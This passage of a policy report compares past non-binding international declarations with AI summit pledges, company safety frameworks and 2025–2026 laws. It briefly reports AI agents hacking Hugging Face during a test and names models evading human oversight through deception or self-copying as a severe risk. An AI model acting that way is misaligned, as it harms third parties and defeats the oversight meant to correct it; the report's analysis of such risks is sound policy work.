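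The club may have had more influence on the countries that stayed out. Skjærseth and colleagues find that an ambitious non-binding group puts pressure on laggards when governments negotiate binding rules, but only if the public cares about the problem and experts broadly agree on the risks and the options. Both conditions eventually held in Britain. It accepted binding cuts at its power stations under a European directive in 1988, and in 1994 it signed a stricter sulphur protocol that set a different limit for each country. By then British scientists had accepted much of the evidence about Scandinavian lakes, and cheap gas was starting to replace coal, so the pressure was at most one of several causes.

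### Landmines

In the 1990s campaigners wanted a complete ban on anti-personnel mines. The UN forum that dealt with mines worked by consensus, so the heaviest users could block a ban. Canada therefore held a conference outside that forum in October 1996. Canada's ambassador reported in the United Nations' *General and Complete Disarmament* (1996) that 50 states at the conference had called for a legally binding ban as soon as possible.

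At the end of the conference, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa in fourteen months to sign a finished treaty. In December 1997, 122 of them did, and the treaty took effect in March 1999, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). The negotiators mentioned the 1996 declaration in the treaty's preamble, so the two are clearly linked, but this is weak evidence that the declaration caused the treaty. The governments that endorsed the declaration had said in it that they wanted a treaty, and Axworthy's deadline probably did more to bring it about.

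The United States took part in the 1996 conference but left the treaty talks when the other governments rejected its proposals. According to the Arms Control Association, Axworthy said those governments "were not prepared to pay any price" for American participation. China and Russia never joined the treaty. A ban could work without the largest military powers because a country that clears its own minefields benefits whatever the others do, and few of the early members expected to need mines.

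*Global Rift* reports that 94 countries have together destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and that the number of states with mined land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024. The United States did not join the Mine Ban Treaty but mostly behaved as if it had. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, notes that it stopped making new mines, used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002, and gave none to other countries until it sent some to Ukraine in 2024. The treaty achieved this even though its verification was weak by arms control standards. Campaigners partly made up for this weakness by publishing an annual report, *Landmine Monitor*.

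But in the summer of 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave the Ottawa Convention, and the last of the withdrawals took effect in February 2026. Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs attributes the country's withdrawal to its defence needs after Russia's invasion of Ukraine (*Finland's withdrawal from Ottawa Convention to take effect*). All five countries had joined well before the full-scale invasion, the Baltic states between 2003 and 2005 and Finland and Poland later, according to the Estonian defence think tank ICDS (2026). The ban had been only a small burden on them in peacetime, and when they came to believe that it could lose them a war, the legal duty delayed their exit only by the six months' notice.

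Ukraine had even less freedom to leave, because a member at war cannot complete a withdrawal. In July 2025 it instead announced that it was suspending the treaty, which the treaty does not allow. The other members formally rejected the suspension that December but had no penalty to impose. In the same month, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered a new policy that would let American commanders use mines anywhere. He could end the earlier American restraint with a memo because it was based only on policy.

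Critics of the withdrawals often cite the number of people killed or injured by mines and other leftover explosives, which reached 6,929 in 2025, the most since 2020. The Associated Press's *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) attributes the rise mainly to the civil war in Myanmar and the return of refugees to Syria. Neither country is a member of the treaty, and together they account for half the total. The five withdrawals came too late to have much effect on the 2025 figure, but they could still affect later totals, since Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to start making mines again. The treaty still has 162 members.

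### Forests

At the Rio conference in 1992, the United States and European governments wanted a treaty on forests. Malaysia, India and other developing countries saw this as interference with their right to use their own land. Governments settled for a text titled "Non-legally binding authoritative statement of principles", which contained no targets or dates.

Global Forest Review's *Deforestation and Restoration Targets Tracker* (2026) lists 39 countries as signatories of the 2014 New York Declaration on Forests, which included promises to halve the loss of natural forests by 2020 and end it by 2030. In Glasgow in 2021, governments promised to halt and reverse forest loss by 2030. Hoppe and Scheewel (2026), in *Glasgow Declaration on Forests and Land-use*, count 143 governments and the European Union as signatories, which together have 90% of the world's forests. Participation had more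 than tripled, but the deadline was the same as in 2014. Hoppe and Scheewel found global deforestation largely unchanged over eight years, so the target of halving forest loss by 2020 was not met.

Nitnaware's (2026) *Global deforestation falls 15 per cent, but world remains off track* reports that the world lost about seven million hectares of forest in 2025, 15% less than the year before. Global Forest Review puts deforestation in 2025 at 17% below the average for 2018 to 2020. It should have been 50% below to be on a straight line to the Glasgow target of zero in 2030. Countries therefore cleared roughly 70% more than that path allowed. Since 2021 the excess has added up to 10.7 million hectares, slightly more than the area of Iceland.

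The long-term trend is more encouraging. The UN's 2025 forest assessment found that net forest loss, which subtracts new and regrown forest, has more than halved since 1990, according to Eco-Business' *UN report*. But most of the declarations' deadlines concern the clearing of existing forest, which new plantations do not replace. The decline also began in the 1990s, so it is weak evidence that the promises made in 2014 and 2021 worked.

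Hoppe and Scheewel compare deforestation in ten countries that signed the declaration and ten that did not. Between 2020 and 2024, deforestation in the signatories changed by between −9.6% and +7.3% a year, relative to the 2020 level, while it hardly changed in the others. However, they count China and Russia as non-signatories, although both endorsed the declaration in 2021. (The signatories' 90% share of the world's forests must include Russia, which has about a fifth.) The comparison is therefore of little use for estimating the declaration's effect, but the wide range among the signatories is still informative.

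Hoppe and Scheewel attribute that range largely to national policies and governments, and evidence from Brazil and Colombia supports this explanation. Brazil signed in Glasgow under Jair Bolsonaro and Colombia under Iván Duque. Deforestation fell sharply in both countries under their successors, although the pledge had not changed. In Indonesia, one official called the pledge "unfair" within days of the conference and said that the country would aim for no net loss, which allows clearing as long as enough trees grow elsewhere. Indonesia's loss of primary forest has risen since 2021.

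Forests are an awkward case for the idea that fast detection sustains cooperation, because anyone with satellite images can see a clearing within weeks. However, according to Global Forest Review, governments never agreed on common definitions, baselines or reports, so a country can dispute what the images prove. Detection also has no effect if nobody responds. Land for cattle, soy or palm oil earns money every year, while forest protection and restoration received $6 billion worldwide in 2024, or 0.3% of climate finance. Forests had no equivalent of the ozone fund or the ozone trade rules. The European Union passed a law in 2023 to keep out goods from newly cleared land, but has postponed it more than once.

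Governments still use voluntary declarations. In November 2026, Brazil published a global roadmap for halting deforestation, which the World Resources Institute's *STATEMENT* (2026) describes as a way to coordinate national action, cooperation and finance. Not everyone signed on, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). The declarations can't fairly be blamed for the lack of a treaty, since the opponents of 1992 would have blocked one anyway, but three decades of promises have not visibly weakened that opposition.

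### The Helsinki Final Act

In August 1975 the leaders of 35 states, including the United States, the Soviet Union and almost every country in Europe, signed the Helsinki Final Act. They stated in the text that it was not eligible for registration as a treaty with the United Nations. The Soviet government wanted the West to accept Europe's post-war borders, Western governments wanted promises on human rights and on contact between people across the Iron Curtain, and both accepted terms they disliked to reach an agreement.

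The signatories also agreed to meet again to review progress. Western diplomats used the review meetings, some of which lasted for years, to raise the cases of imprisoned dissidents. Soviet newspapers had printed the full text, and in 1976 a group of Moscow dissidents began to collect evidence of violations. Activists in Czechoslovakia and elsewhere did the same. The authorities responded with arrests, and the Moscow group had to disband in 1982. For about a decade, the human rights promises helped critics of communist governments more than they improved how those governments behaved.

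The political scientist Daniel Thomas argues that these networks helped to bring down communism in Europe. Other scholars put more weight on Mikhail Gorbachev's decisions and the failing Soviet economy. Both could be true, because the activists had an organisation and an agreed text ready when Gorbachev began to allow reform. But it is very hard to say how much later or differently the regimes would have fallen without the networks.

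The military provisions are easier to trace. In 1975 the signatories promised to give 21 days' notice of exercises with more than 25,000 troops. In Stockholm in 1986 they lowered the figure to 13,000, doubled the notice period, and agreed to allow inspections on their territory with no right of refusal. That agreement was also non-binding, which supports Shelton's suggestion that states will sometimes accept monitoring in a non-binding form first. In 1990 the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed a binding treaty that limited tanks, artillery and aircraft in Europe.

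The review meetings gradually turned into a permanent body, known since 1995 as the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). It has 57 participating states and still no founding treaty. It has survived the end of the Soviet Union, but its decisions need consensus, which gives every member a veto. Russia broke the central promise on borders when it seized Crimea in 2014 and again when it launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. It then refused to extend the OSCE's monitoring mission there. The 1990 arms treaty was legally binding but proved no more durable. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and withdrew in 2023, though it remains in the OSCE.

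### The precedents compared

The table compares these cases with the earlier ones. Its judgements about checking and cost are rough and apply to the period when governments made each promise.

| Declaration | Binding rule that followed | Years between | Did the leading states take part? | Could others check conduct? | What restraint cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights, 1948 | Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, 1966 | 18 | United States yes, Soviet Union abstained | Poorly | A lot for repressive governments |
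| Helsinki Final Act, 1975 | Treaty on conventional forces, 1990 | 15 | Yes | Troops fairly well, human rights poorly | A lot for communist governments |
| Acid rain, 1984 | Sulphur protocol, 1985 | 1 | Not Britain or the United States | Yes | Little for many members |
| North Sea, 1987 | EU directives, 1991, and OSPAR, 1992 | 4–5 | Yes | Towns and ships yes, farms poorly | Moderate, more for farmers |
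| Climate, Noordwijk 1989 | UN convention with a non-binding target, 1992 | 3 | Yes, after weakening the text | Mostly | A lot |
| Ozone, Helsinki 1989 | London adjustments, 1990 | 1 | Yes | Yes, with few producers | Fairly little, and falling |
| Forests, 1992, 2014 and 2021 | None | None after 34 | Yes in 1992 and 2021 | Yes, but against unclear promises | A lot in some countries |
| Landmines, 1996 | Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | 1 | United States in the declaration only, not China or Russia | Partly | Little in peacetime |
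| Climate, Copenhagen 2009 | Paris Agreement with non-binding targets, 2015 | 6 | Yes | Mostly | A lot |
| HFCs, Bangkok 2010 | Kigali Amendment, 2016 | 6 | Not the main opponents, China and India | Mostly | Moderate |
| Nuclear security, 2010 | No new treaty, but a 2005 amendment took effect in 2016 | None | Yes, until Russia stayed away in 2016 | Removals yes, security poorly | Little |

Nine of the eleven declarations came before a new binding rule, with a median gap of four years (counting the North Sea as four). The share would be far lower in a sample that included forgotten declarations.

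The shortest gaps are the weakest evidence that a declaration caused anything, because in all three one-year cases the governments that made the promise already wanted binding rules and could get them without the opponents' consent. A gap of six or fifteen years leaves more time for a declaration to change minds, as Copenhagen probably did in China and India, but also more time for other things to change them.

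The time between a declaration and a binding rule also affects how soon anyone can judge the AI summits. Five of the nine binding rules took longer than the three years that have passed since Bletchley. Where restraint meant giving up a lot, only the two climate treaties came within six years, and governments reached those by leaving the targets non-binding.

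## Company pledges made at AI summits

It is early to expect a treaty from the AI summits. The companies' promises are easier to assess because their deadline has passed and lawmakers in Europe and three American states have since required part of what the companies promised.

### What the companies promised in Seoul

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. AGORA's archived copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists sixteen signatories. Nine were American: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI from China. Magic, NVIDIA, 01.AI and MiniMax joined later.

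Each company pledged to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025. In the framework, the company had to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them, and explain how it chose those thresholds. It also had to describe how it would keep risks below them and what it would do if a model reached one. "In the extreme", it would not develop or deploy the model at all.

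The pledge gave the companies a lot of discretion. They chose their own thresholds and could change their approach later if they explained the change publicly. They could also withhold sensitive commercial information when publishing it would do disproportionate harm. On outside scrutiny, they promised only to explain "how, if at all" outsiders were involved. The definitions set one stricter standard, that it should be possible to tell whether a model has breached a threshold. This standard mattered for later assessments.

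### Who published a framework

The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, graded the sixteen original signatories at the deadline of 10 February 2025. It found that ten, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not met every part of the pledge. Six companies got an F, which suggests that six had met the pledge in full, four in part, and six barely or not at all. Anthropic got the best grade, a B−. The group thought that every company's thresholds were vague and incomplete, even those of companies that had done what they promised.

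METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, applies a looser test: whether a company has published a framework for severe risks at all. Twelve of the twenty signatories pass in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had published no such framework. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework dealt with AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* counts the same eight companies as failures.

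The number of companies with a published safety framework seems to have stayed at twelve. METR already listed the same twelve in March 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) still lists them in a version that mentions a policy from February 2026. Apparently no company that missed the Paris deadline by more than a few weeks has published a framework since.

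A company can also publish a framework that omits what it promised to include. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records which elements each of the twelve frameworks contained in December 2025. The table shows three of these elements, along with the date of each company's first framework and its overall score from Stelling and colleagues.

| Company | First framework | Sets capability thresholds | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development | Score |
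|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 34% |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 20% |
| Magic | Mid-2024 | Yes | No | Yes | 11% |
| Naver | Mid-2024 | No | Yes | No | 10% |
| G42 | February 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 24% |
| Meta | February 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 21% |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 18% |
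| Amazon | February 2025 | Yes | Yes | No | 18% |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft) | Yes | Yes | No | 16% |
| NVIDIA | Early 2025 | No | No | Yes | 16% |
| Cohere | February 2025 | No | No | No | 8% |

Only six frameworks have all three elements, which are all central to the Seoul pledge. By this measure, 30% of the twenty signatories complied, compared with 60% if publishing any framework is enough. Even 30% is generous, because METR records whether each element is present without judging its strength.

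### What the frameworks contain

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the quality of each framework on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups, which cover how a company identifies risks, analyses them, reduces them, and assigns responsibility for them internally. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it never mentions, 50% for decent information with important gaps, and 100% for meeting the highest standard. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than a firm commitment such as "we will".

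The median overall score was 18%. The benchmark is deliberately ambitious, and nuclear engineers have had decades to develop their practices, so it is more useful to compare the companies with the best practices among themselves. A company that copied the best answer any of the twelve had given on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Much of the shortfall is therefore not due to immature science.

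Some of the gaps are also failures to meet commitments the companies made in Seoul. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, meaning how much harm it would accept and at what probability. Many thresholds use words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, so an outsider can't tell when a model has crossed one. Most frameworks also leave it unclear who makes the final decision on pausing development.

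The scores have limits. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third. Rankings also depend heavily on the method. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, which looks at a wider range of safety work, gave them 5% and 20%. The scores also assess only what companies write down, and a company might do more or less than that. xAI, for example, said in its framework that it would share evaluation results, then released its Grok 4 model without the usual document describing them.

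### The White House pledges as a comparison

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to measure whether sixteen companies had acted on eight promises they made to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024. The promises included testing models before release, sharing information about risks and labelling AI-generated content. Wang and colleagues split the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched each company's own publications, up to the end of 2024, for evidence that it had done each thing.

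The average score was 53%, ranging from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. This cannot be compared with SaferAI's 18%, because one study measures whether companies did certain things and the other measures how thorough their plans are. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it. The average there was 17%, and eleven companies got zero. But a company has good reasons not to publish how it guards something so valuable, and some of the sixteen mostly do not develop models, so 17% probably understates how well companies protect their weights.

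The six highest scorers were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and companies that signed earlier tended to do better. That looks like a selection effect, since companies with established safety teams had the least to change and so could sign first. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report on their actions six months after making a pledge, partly to clarify whether the pledge changed what they did. Nobody had set up such monitoring for the White House promises.

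### What did the Seoul pledge change?

Three companies had frameworks before the Seoul summit. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, after METR proposed the idea, and OpenAI followed that December. Google DeepMind published its own four days before the Seoul announcement, so the approaching summit may have affected the timing, but the company was clearly already working on it. The summit did little to produce these three frameworks, which came from the companies with arguably the most capable models of the time.

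The other nine came afterwards, and their timing is the best evidence that the pledge had an effect. At least six companies published their frameworks in February 2025, the month of the Seoul deadline. Before the Bletchley summit, the British government had asked leading companies for their safety policies, and Amazon, Meta and Microsoft replied with general descriptions of what they were doing. They did not publish frameworks with risk thresholds until the deadline sixteen months later. Leaders at the nuclear security summits similarly hurried to finish projects.

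The nine later frameworks were weaker, averaging 16% on the scores above, compared with 29% for the three companies that started before Seoul. Some of this gap must reflect differences in money and staff, since Magic and Cohere are much smaller than Google. Still, the pledge seems to have produced mostly thin documents from companies that were not leading the field.

Comparing signatories with non-signatories gives only weak evidence that signing led companies to publish frameworks. All twelve frameworks came from signatories, and two large Chinese developers that did not sign, Alibaba and DeepSeek, published none. But the Chinese companies that did sign (Zhipu, 01.AI and MiniMax) published none either. Outside China, at least, the companies willing to write a framework were probably also the ones willing to sign.

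The Seoul pledge to hold back a model that a company could otherwise sell is harder to keep than the pledge to publish a document, and there is little evidence on whether any company has held one back because of it. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns in September 2026, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the next day that the company was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model". This is the kind of restraint the pledge called for, but a company might also delay a release to protect its reputation or avoid lawsuits.

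### How the promises changed

Some later revisions made the frameworks broader. Google DeepMind's third version, from September 2025, covers harmful manipulation and models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, neither of which was in the first. Others loosened them. xAI's draft of February 2025 included specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In July the company released Grok 4, whose hacking abilities exceeded the draft's thresholds, and in August it published a final version without them, as Stelling and colleagues point out. (METR still counts xAI's policy as having thresholds, because it contains numerical limits of other kinds.)

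Several companies also made their promises depend on their competitors. Google DeepMind warned in February 2025 that it might adopt some safeguards only if others adopted similar ones. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its policy so that it could relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable protection, provided OpenAI publicly disclosed that it was doing so. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with one that separates what the company will do regardless of others from stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry. The earlier policy had committed Anthropic to pause training if its safeguards were inadequate. The new one instead promises regular public reports on the risks of its models.

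A conditional promise can still influence behavior. In the repeated game described earlier, each player complies because the other would otherwise go back to racing. But the companies have no agreed way to tell who has stopped complying, and a single determined competitor could release all of them from their pledges at once.

The Seoul text allows companies to revise their frameworks if they give reasons, so a company that loosens its policy without explaining why has broken the pledge even if the new policy is defensible. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened without clear justification, and that outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible correction from a retreat without a log of changes.

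### From frameworks to law

Within sixteen months of the Seoul summit, both the European Union and California had rules that rely on safety frameworks. Lawmakers moved quickly compared with the earlier declarations, though they did not need other governments to agree.

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models could cause what it calls systemic risks. A company can show that it meets them by following a code of practice published in July 2025, which requires it to give the EU's AI Office a framework. The code calls for risk tiers that are measurable and "defined in terms of model capabilities", much like the thresholds in the Seoul pledge. It also comes closest to the pledge's promise of restraint, since a signatory may proceed with a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable. The company makes that judgement, but since August 2026 the European Commission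 has been able to fine companies that breach the Act. Signing the code is optional, and Meta, which refused, would have to show compliance some other way. Mistral, which never published the framework it had promised in Seoul, signed the code and must now give one to the AI Office.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The law, as quoted by METR, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. A company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues say it is still unclear what would count as a violation.

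New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The version legislators passed in 2025 would also have banned companies from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law closer to California's.

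Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. This requirement goes well beyond the Seoul pledges, which companies could satisfy by explaining that no outsiders were involved.

All four sets of rules build on the frameworks, but they did not necessarily come from the summit. EU lawmakers told the drafters of codes to take "international approaches" into account but did not name Seoul. In the opening findings of SB 53, California's legislators credited major developers, rather than a summit, with making frameworks an industry best practice, but complained that not all of these developers reported consistently. New York and Illinois could have drawn on California's law.

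California's legislators had earlier considered a similar measure, SB 1047, which would have required developers to write and follow a safety protocol. The bill was introduced in February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The Seoul commitments, SB 1047 and SB 53 all draw on ideas that METR and Anthropic were developing in 2023, so their resemblance is weak evidence that one led to another.

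Seoul's most plausible contribution is the more modest one of making frameworks easier to require by law. By early 2025 about a dozen companies had them, up from three, and it is easier to require something that most of an industry already does. Companies that had published frameworks could hardly call them impossible, and they had a reason to want their competitors to carry the same burden. If so, the voluntary pledge did help prepare the way for law, but probably as one cause among several.

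The main pledge that became law, especially in the United States, was to publish and follow a framework. Companies still set most of the thresholds themselves. In an experiment by Del Ponte and colleagues, fines for exceeding self-chosen limits did not reduce average output, because players could set higher limits. A company that faces a fine for breaking its own framework can likewise promise less in it. Anthropic published a separate document for legal compliance in December 2025, and Stelling and colleagues found it less comprehensive than the company's voluntary policy. That may be ordinary caution by lawyers, but it would also fit a pattern of companies promising less when their promises are enforceable.

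Congress could still change the American rules through the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that Representative Jay Obernolte drafted in July. It would provide for federal oversight of how companies develop and deploy frontier AI.

### New pledges in late 2026

Companies have kept making voluntary promises, including in Paris in November 2026. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord at the White House. The companies agreed to adopt strong internal controls, have an independent external auditor assess them, and set up a board committee to examine the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no legal force, though according to its text "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time.

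All six companies had already joined the Seoul commitments (NVIDIA after the summit, and SpaceX through xAI, which is now part of it). Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had already promised to. The auditors are the most useful addition, because outsiders cannot tell whether a company follows its own policy without independent audits. Seven of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues studied scored zero on internal audit.

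The original accord had no dates, but the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By the end of 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, when each company will also "aim" to have had an independent board committee review its compliance. Outsiders will be able to check most of this within weeks. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and hiring an auditor doesn't ensure a good audit. A company could choose one with little expertise or independence, or give it too little access to find problems.

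The day after those dates were set, King Charles hosted a reception at Buckingham Palace to mark the publication of the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for "human-centred" AI. They grew out of a meeting the king held in Scotland in September and the confidential discussions that followed. Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) lists Google DeepMind, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the participants. The principles call for prudence at the frontier, human accountability and a fair sharing of AI's benefits and burdens. The foundation says they are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system, so they are closer to the Bletchley Declaration than to the Seoul commitments, and a watchdog group would find it hard to grade companies' compliance with them.

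## Government action after the AI summits

Governments promised less at the AI summits than companies did, and their promises have had mixed results. They let their most specific plan, for shared limits on dangerous models, lapse within nine months. But a network of government institutes that test models survived a change of government in Washington. In late 2026, several governments began writing about severe risks again.

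### Severe risks in the four summit texts

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, governments recognised a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They were especially worried about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and also mentioned losing control of AI systems. They did not describe what a dangerous model would be able to do.

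Technology ministers at the AI Seoul Summit gave two examples of severe risk in their *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). One is a model that could meaningfully help non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons. The other is a model that could evade human oversight, for instance through deception or by copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to identify thresholds at which such risks would be severe without safeguards, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit, in France. The UK government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, presented this as a commitment by 27 nations, which is firmer than the ministers' own wording. China attended the meeting but did not join the statement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at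 Seoul summit* (2024).

The French organisers of the February 2025 summit widened the agenda to include jobs, energy and access to AI. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *India, China, over 50 other countries sign declaration*, reported that discussion of AI risks was sidelined. *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (AI Action Summit, 2025) praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their work on safety and noted the companies' voluntary commitments, but contained nothing about catastrophic harm or the Seoul thresholds. The signatories' most concrete actions were a platform for public interest AI, with nine founding countries, and an observatory on AI's energy use.

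China signed the Paris statement, while the United States and the United Kingdom did not. The two refusals had different motives. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned the summit against excessive regulation, whereas the British government complained that the statement was vague and did too little on national security. At least in the British case, then, the text was not too demanding. (The count of 58 countries in The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025) is probably one too high, because an early list of 58 includes Estonia twice.)

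Endorsing the statement was minor paperwork for the European Union. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025), a note dated six days before the summit, asked member states' ambassadors to approve the text by written procedure as an "NBI", or non-binding instrument. This process differs greatly from the slow negotiation that Chayes and Chayes thought could change what governments want.

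A year later, the official text from New Delhi no longer mentioned severe risk. It contains the word "voluntary" ten times but never "risk" or "safety" (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). Governments at Bletchley had called it "especially urgent" to better understand the risks of frontier AI, but many of the same governments wrote in New Delhi only that understanding "the potential security aspects remains important".

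The ministry lists 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund as endorsers. Earlier counts were slightly lower, apparently because governments kept joining. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) gave 86 countries and two organisations, and Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) gave 89 countries and the EU.

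| Text | Countries | United States | China | United Kingdom | Severe risks | Most specific plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Possible catastrophic harm | Meet again in 2024 |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | 27 | Yes | No | Yes | Weapons, evading human oversight | Propose risk thresholds before the Paris summit |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 57 | No | Yes | No | Not mentioned | A platform for public interest AI |
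| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned | Voluntary platforms and guidance, without targets |

The Bletchley and New Delhi texts are the only ones that both the United States and China endorsed, and neither contained specific requests for action on dangerous models. Four texts are too few to establish a pattern, and the Paris statement also contained few requests on safety. Still, the American signature in New Delhi is more likely to reflect a text that was easier to accept than renewed cooperation on safety. The endorsers promised to respect national sovereignty and spoke well of "industry-led voluntary measures", which suited an American government that opposed regulation.

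### What lapsed and what lasted

The clearest failure is the Seoul ministers' plan for thresholds by the Paris summit. Governments adopted none there or in New Delhi. When a smaller group met in Paris in November 2026, Stanciuc noted that it still had no shared risk limits. Companies have set their own thresholds instead, with the weaknesses described above.

Shared thresholds would have made it easier to see when a company had exceeded an acceptable level of risk and harder for a company to choose a limit that suited it, although they would not have marked exactly where the danger starts.

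The summits also lost much of their power to set deadlines, which Velasco and colleagues had praised. The Bletchley text and *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian government, 2024) both refer to the next meeting, but the Paris and New Delhi texts name no next summit in the series and give governments nothing to finish before one.

There will be another summit, in Geneva in 2027. Partnership on AI's *Building Momentum* promises to track progress on the commitments from all the summits so far. This could be useful because the governments never appointed anyone to do it, but the partnership is a non-profit and cannot make governments answer its questions. Velasco and colleagues had recommended a small permanent team, and a core group of leading AI countries that would keep working on advanced AI while a wider group discussed its benefits. Instead, more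 countries endorsed the declarations, and advanced AI dropped out of the text.

The network of safety institutes has lasted better. Ten countries and the EU agreed in Seoul to link their institutes, and the network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members have since tested models together and compared their methods. In 2025, the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Britain renamed its own the AI Security Institute. The network later changed its name too, to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

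The new names avoid a word that the American government disliked, which may have helped the network survive. Its work also suits a non-binding arrangement, because agreeing on test methods is the kind of coordination problem for which Guzman and Meyer expect soft law to work. But China is not a member, and the network can't stop a company from releasing a model that does badly in its tests.

The international scientific report that governments commissioned at Bletchley has also continued, and its authors published a second full edition in February 2026.

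### The return to safety in 2026

Safety returned to the agenda partly because AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an OpenAI test in the summer of 2026. Aguirre (2026) reports in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* that a UN scientific panel warned on 21 September that safeguards were "unravelling".

The same day, leaders published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It calls for mandatory testing before companies deploy models, independent evaluation and shared reporting of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The convening role goes further than the Seoul plan because it would give an institution a specific task once a model crosses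 a threshold.

The Call's 22 signatures represent 20 countries, not 22 as Aguirre counts, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed and one signature came from the president of the European Commission. The United States, China, Britain and France are not among the 20. The signatories mostly asked others to act, and few of them have a leading AI company to regulate at home.

On 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced another text, known as both the Paris Call and the Paris Declaration. This time companies and governments signed together. They committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, to publishing the non-sensitive results in a standard format, and to sharing information about serious incidents. Developers promised to set up ways to shut down their models, "including during training and internal use". Governments promised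 whistleblowers confidential channels for raising concerns.

These provisions are more exact than anything in the Bletchley text, but they are qualified in similar ways. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The signatories set no dates, and they recognised only the value of exploring whether an international mechanism for incidents would help.

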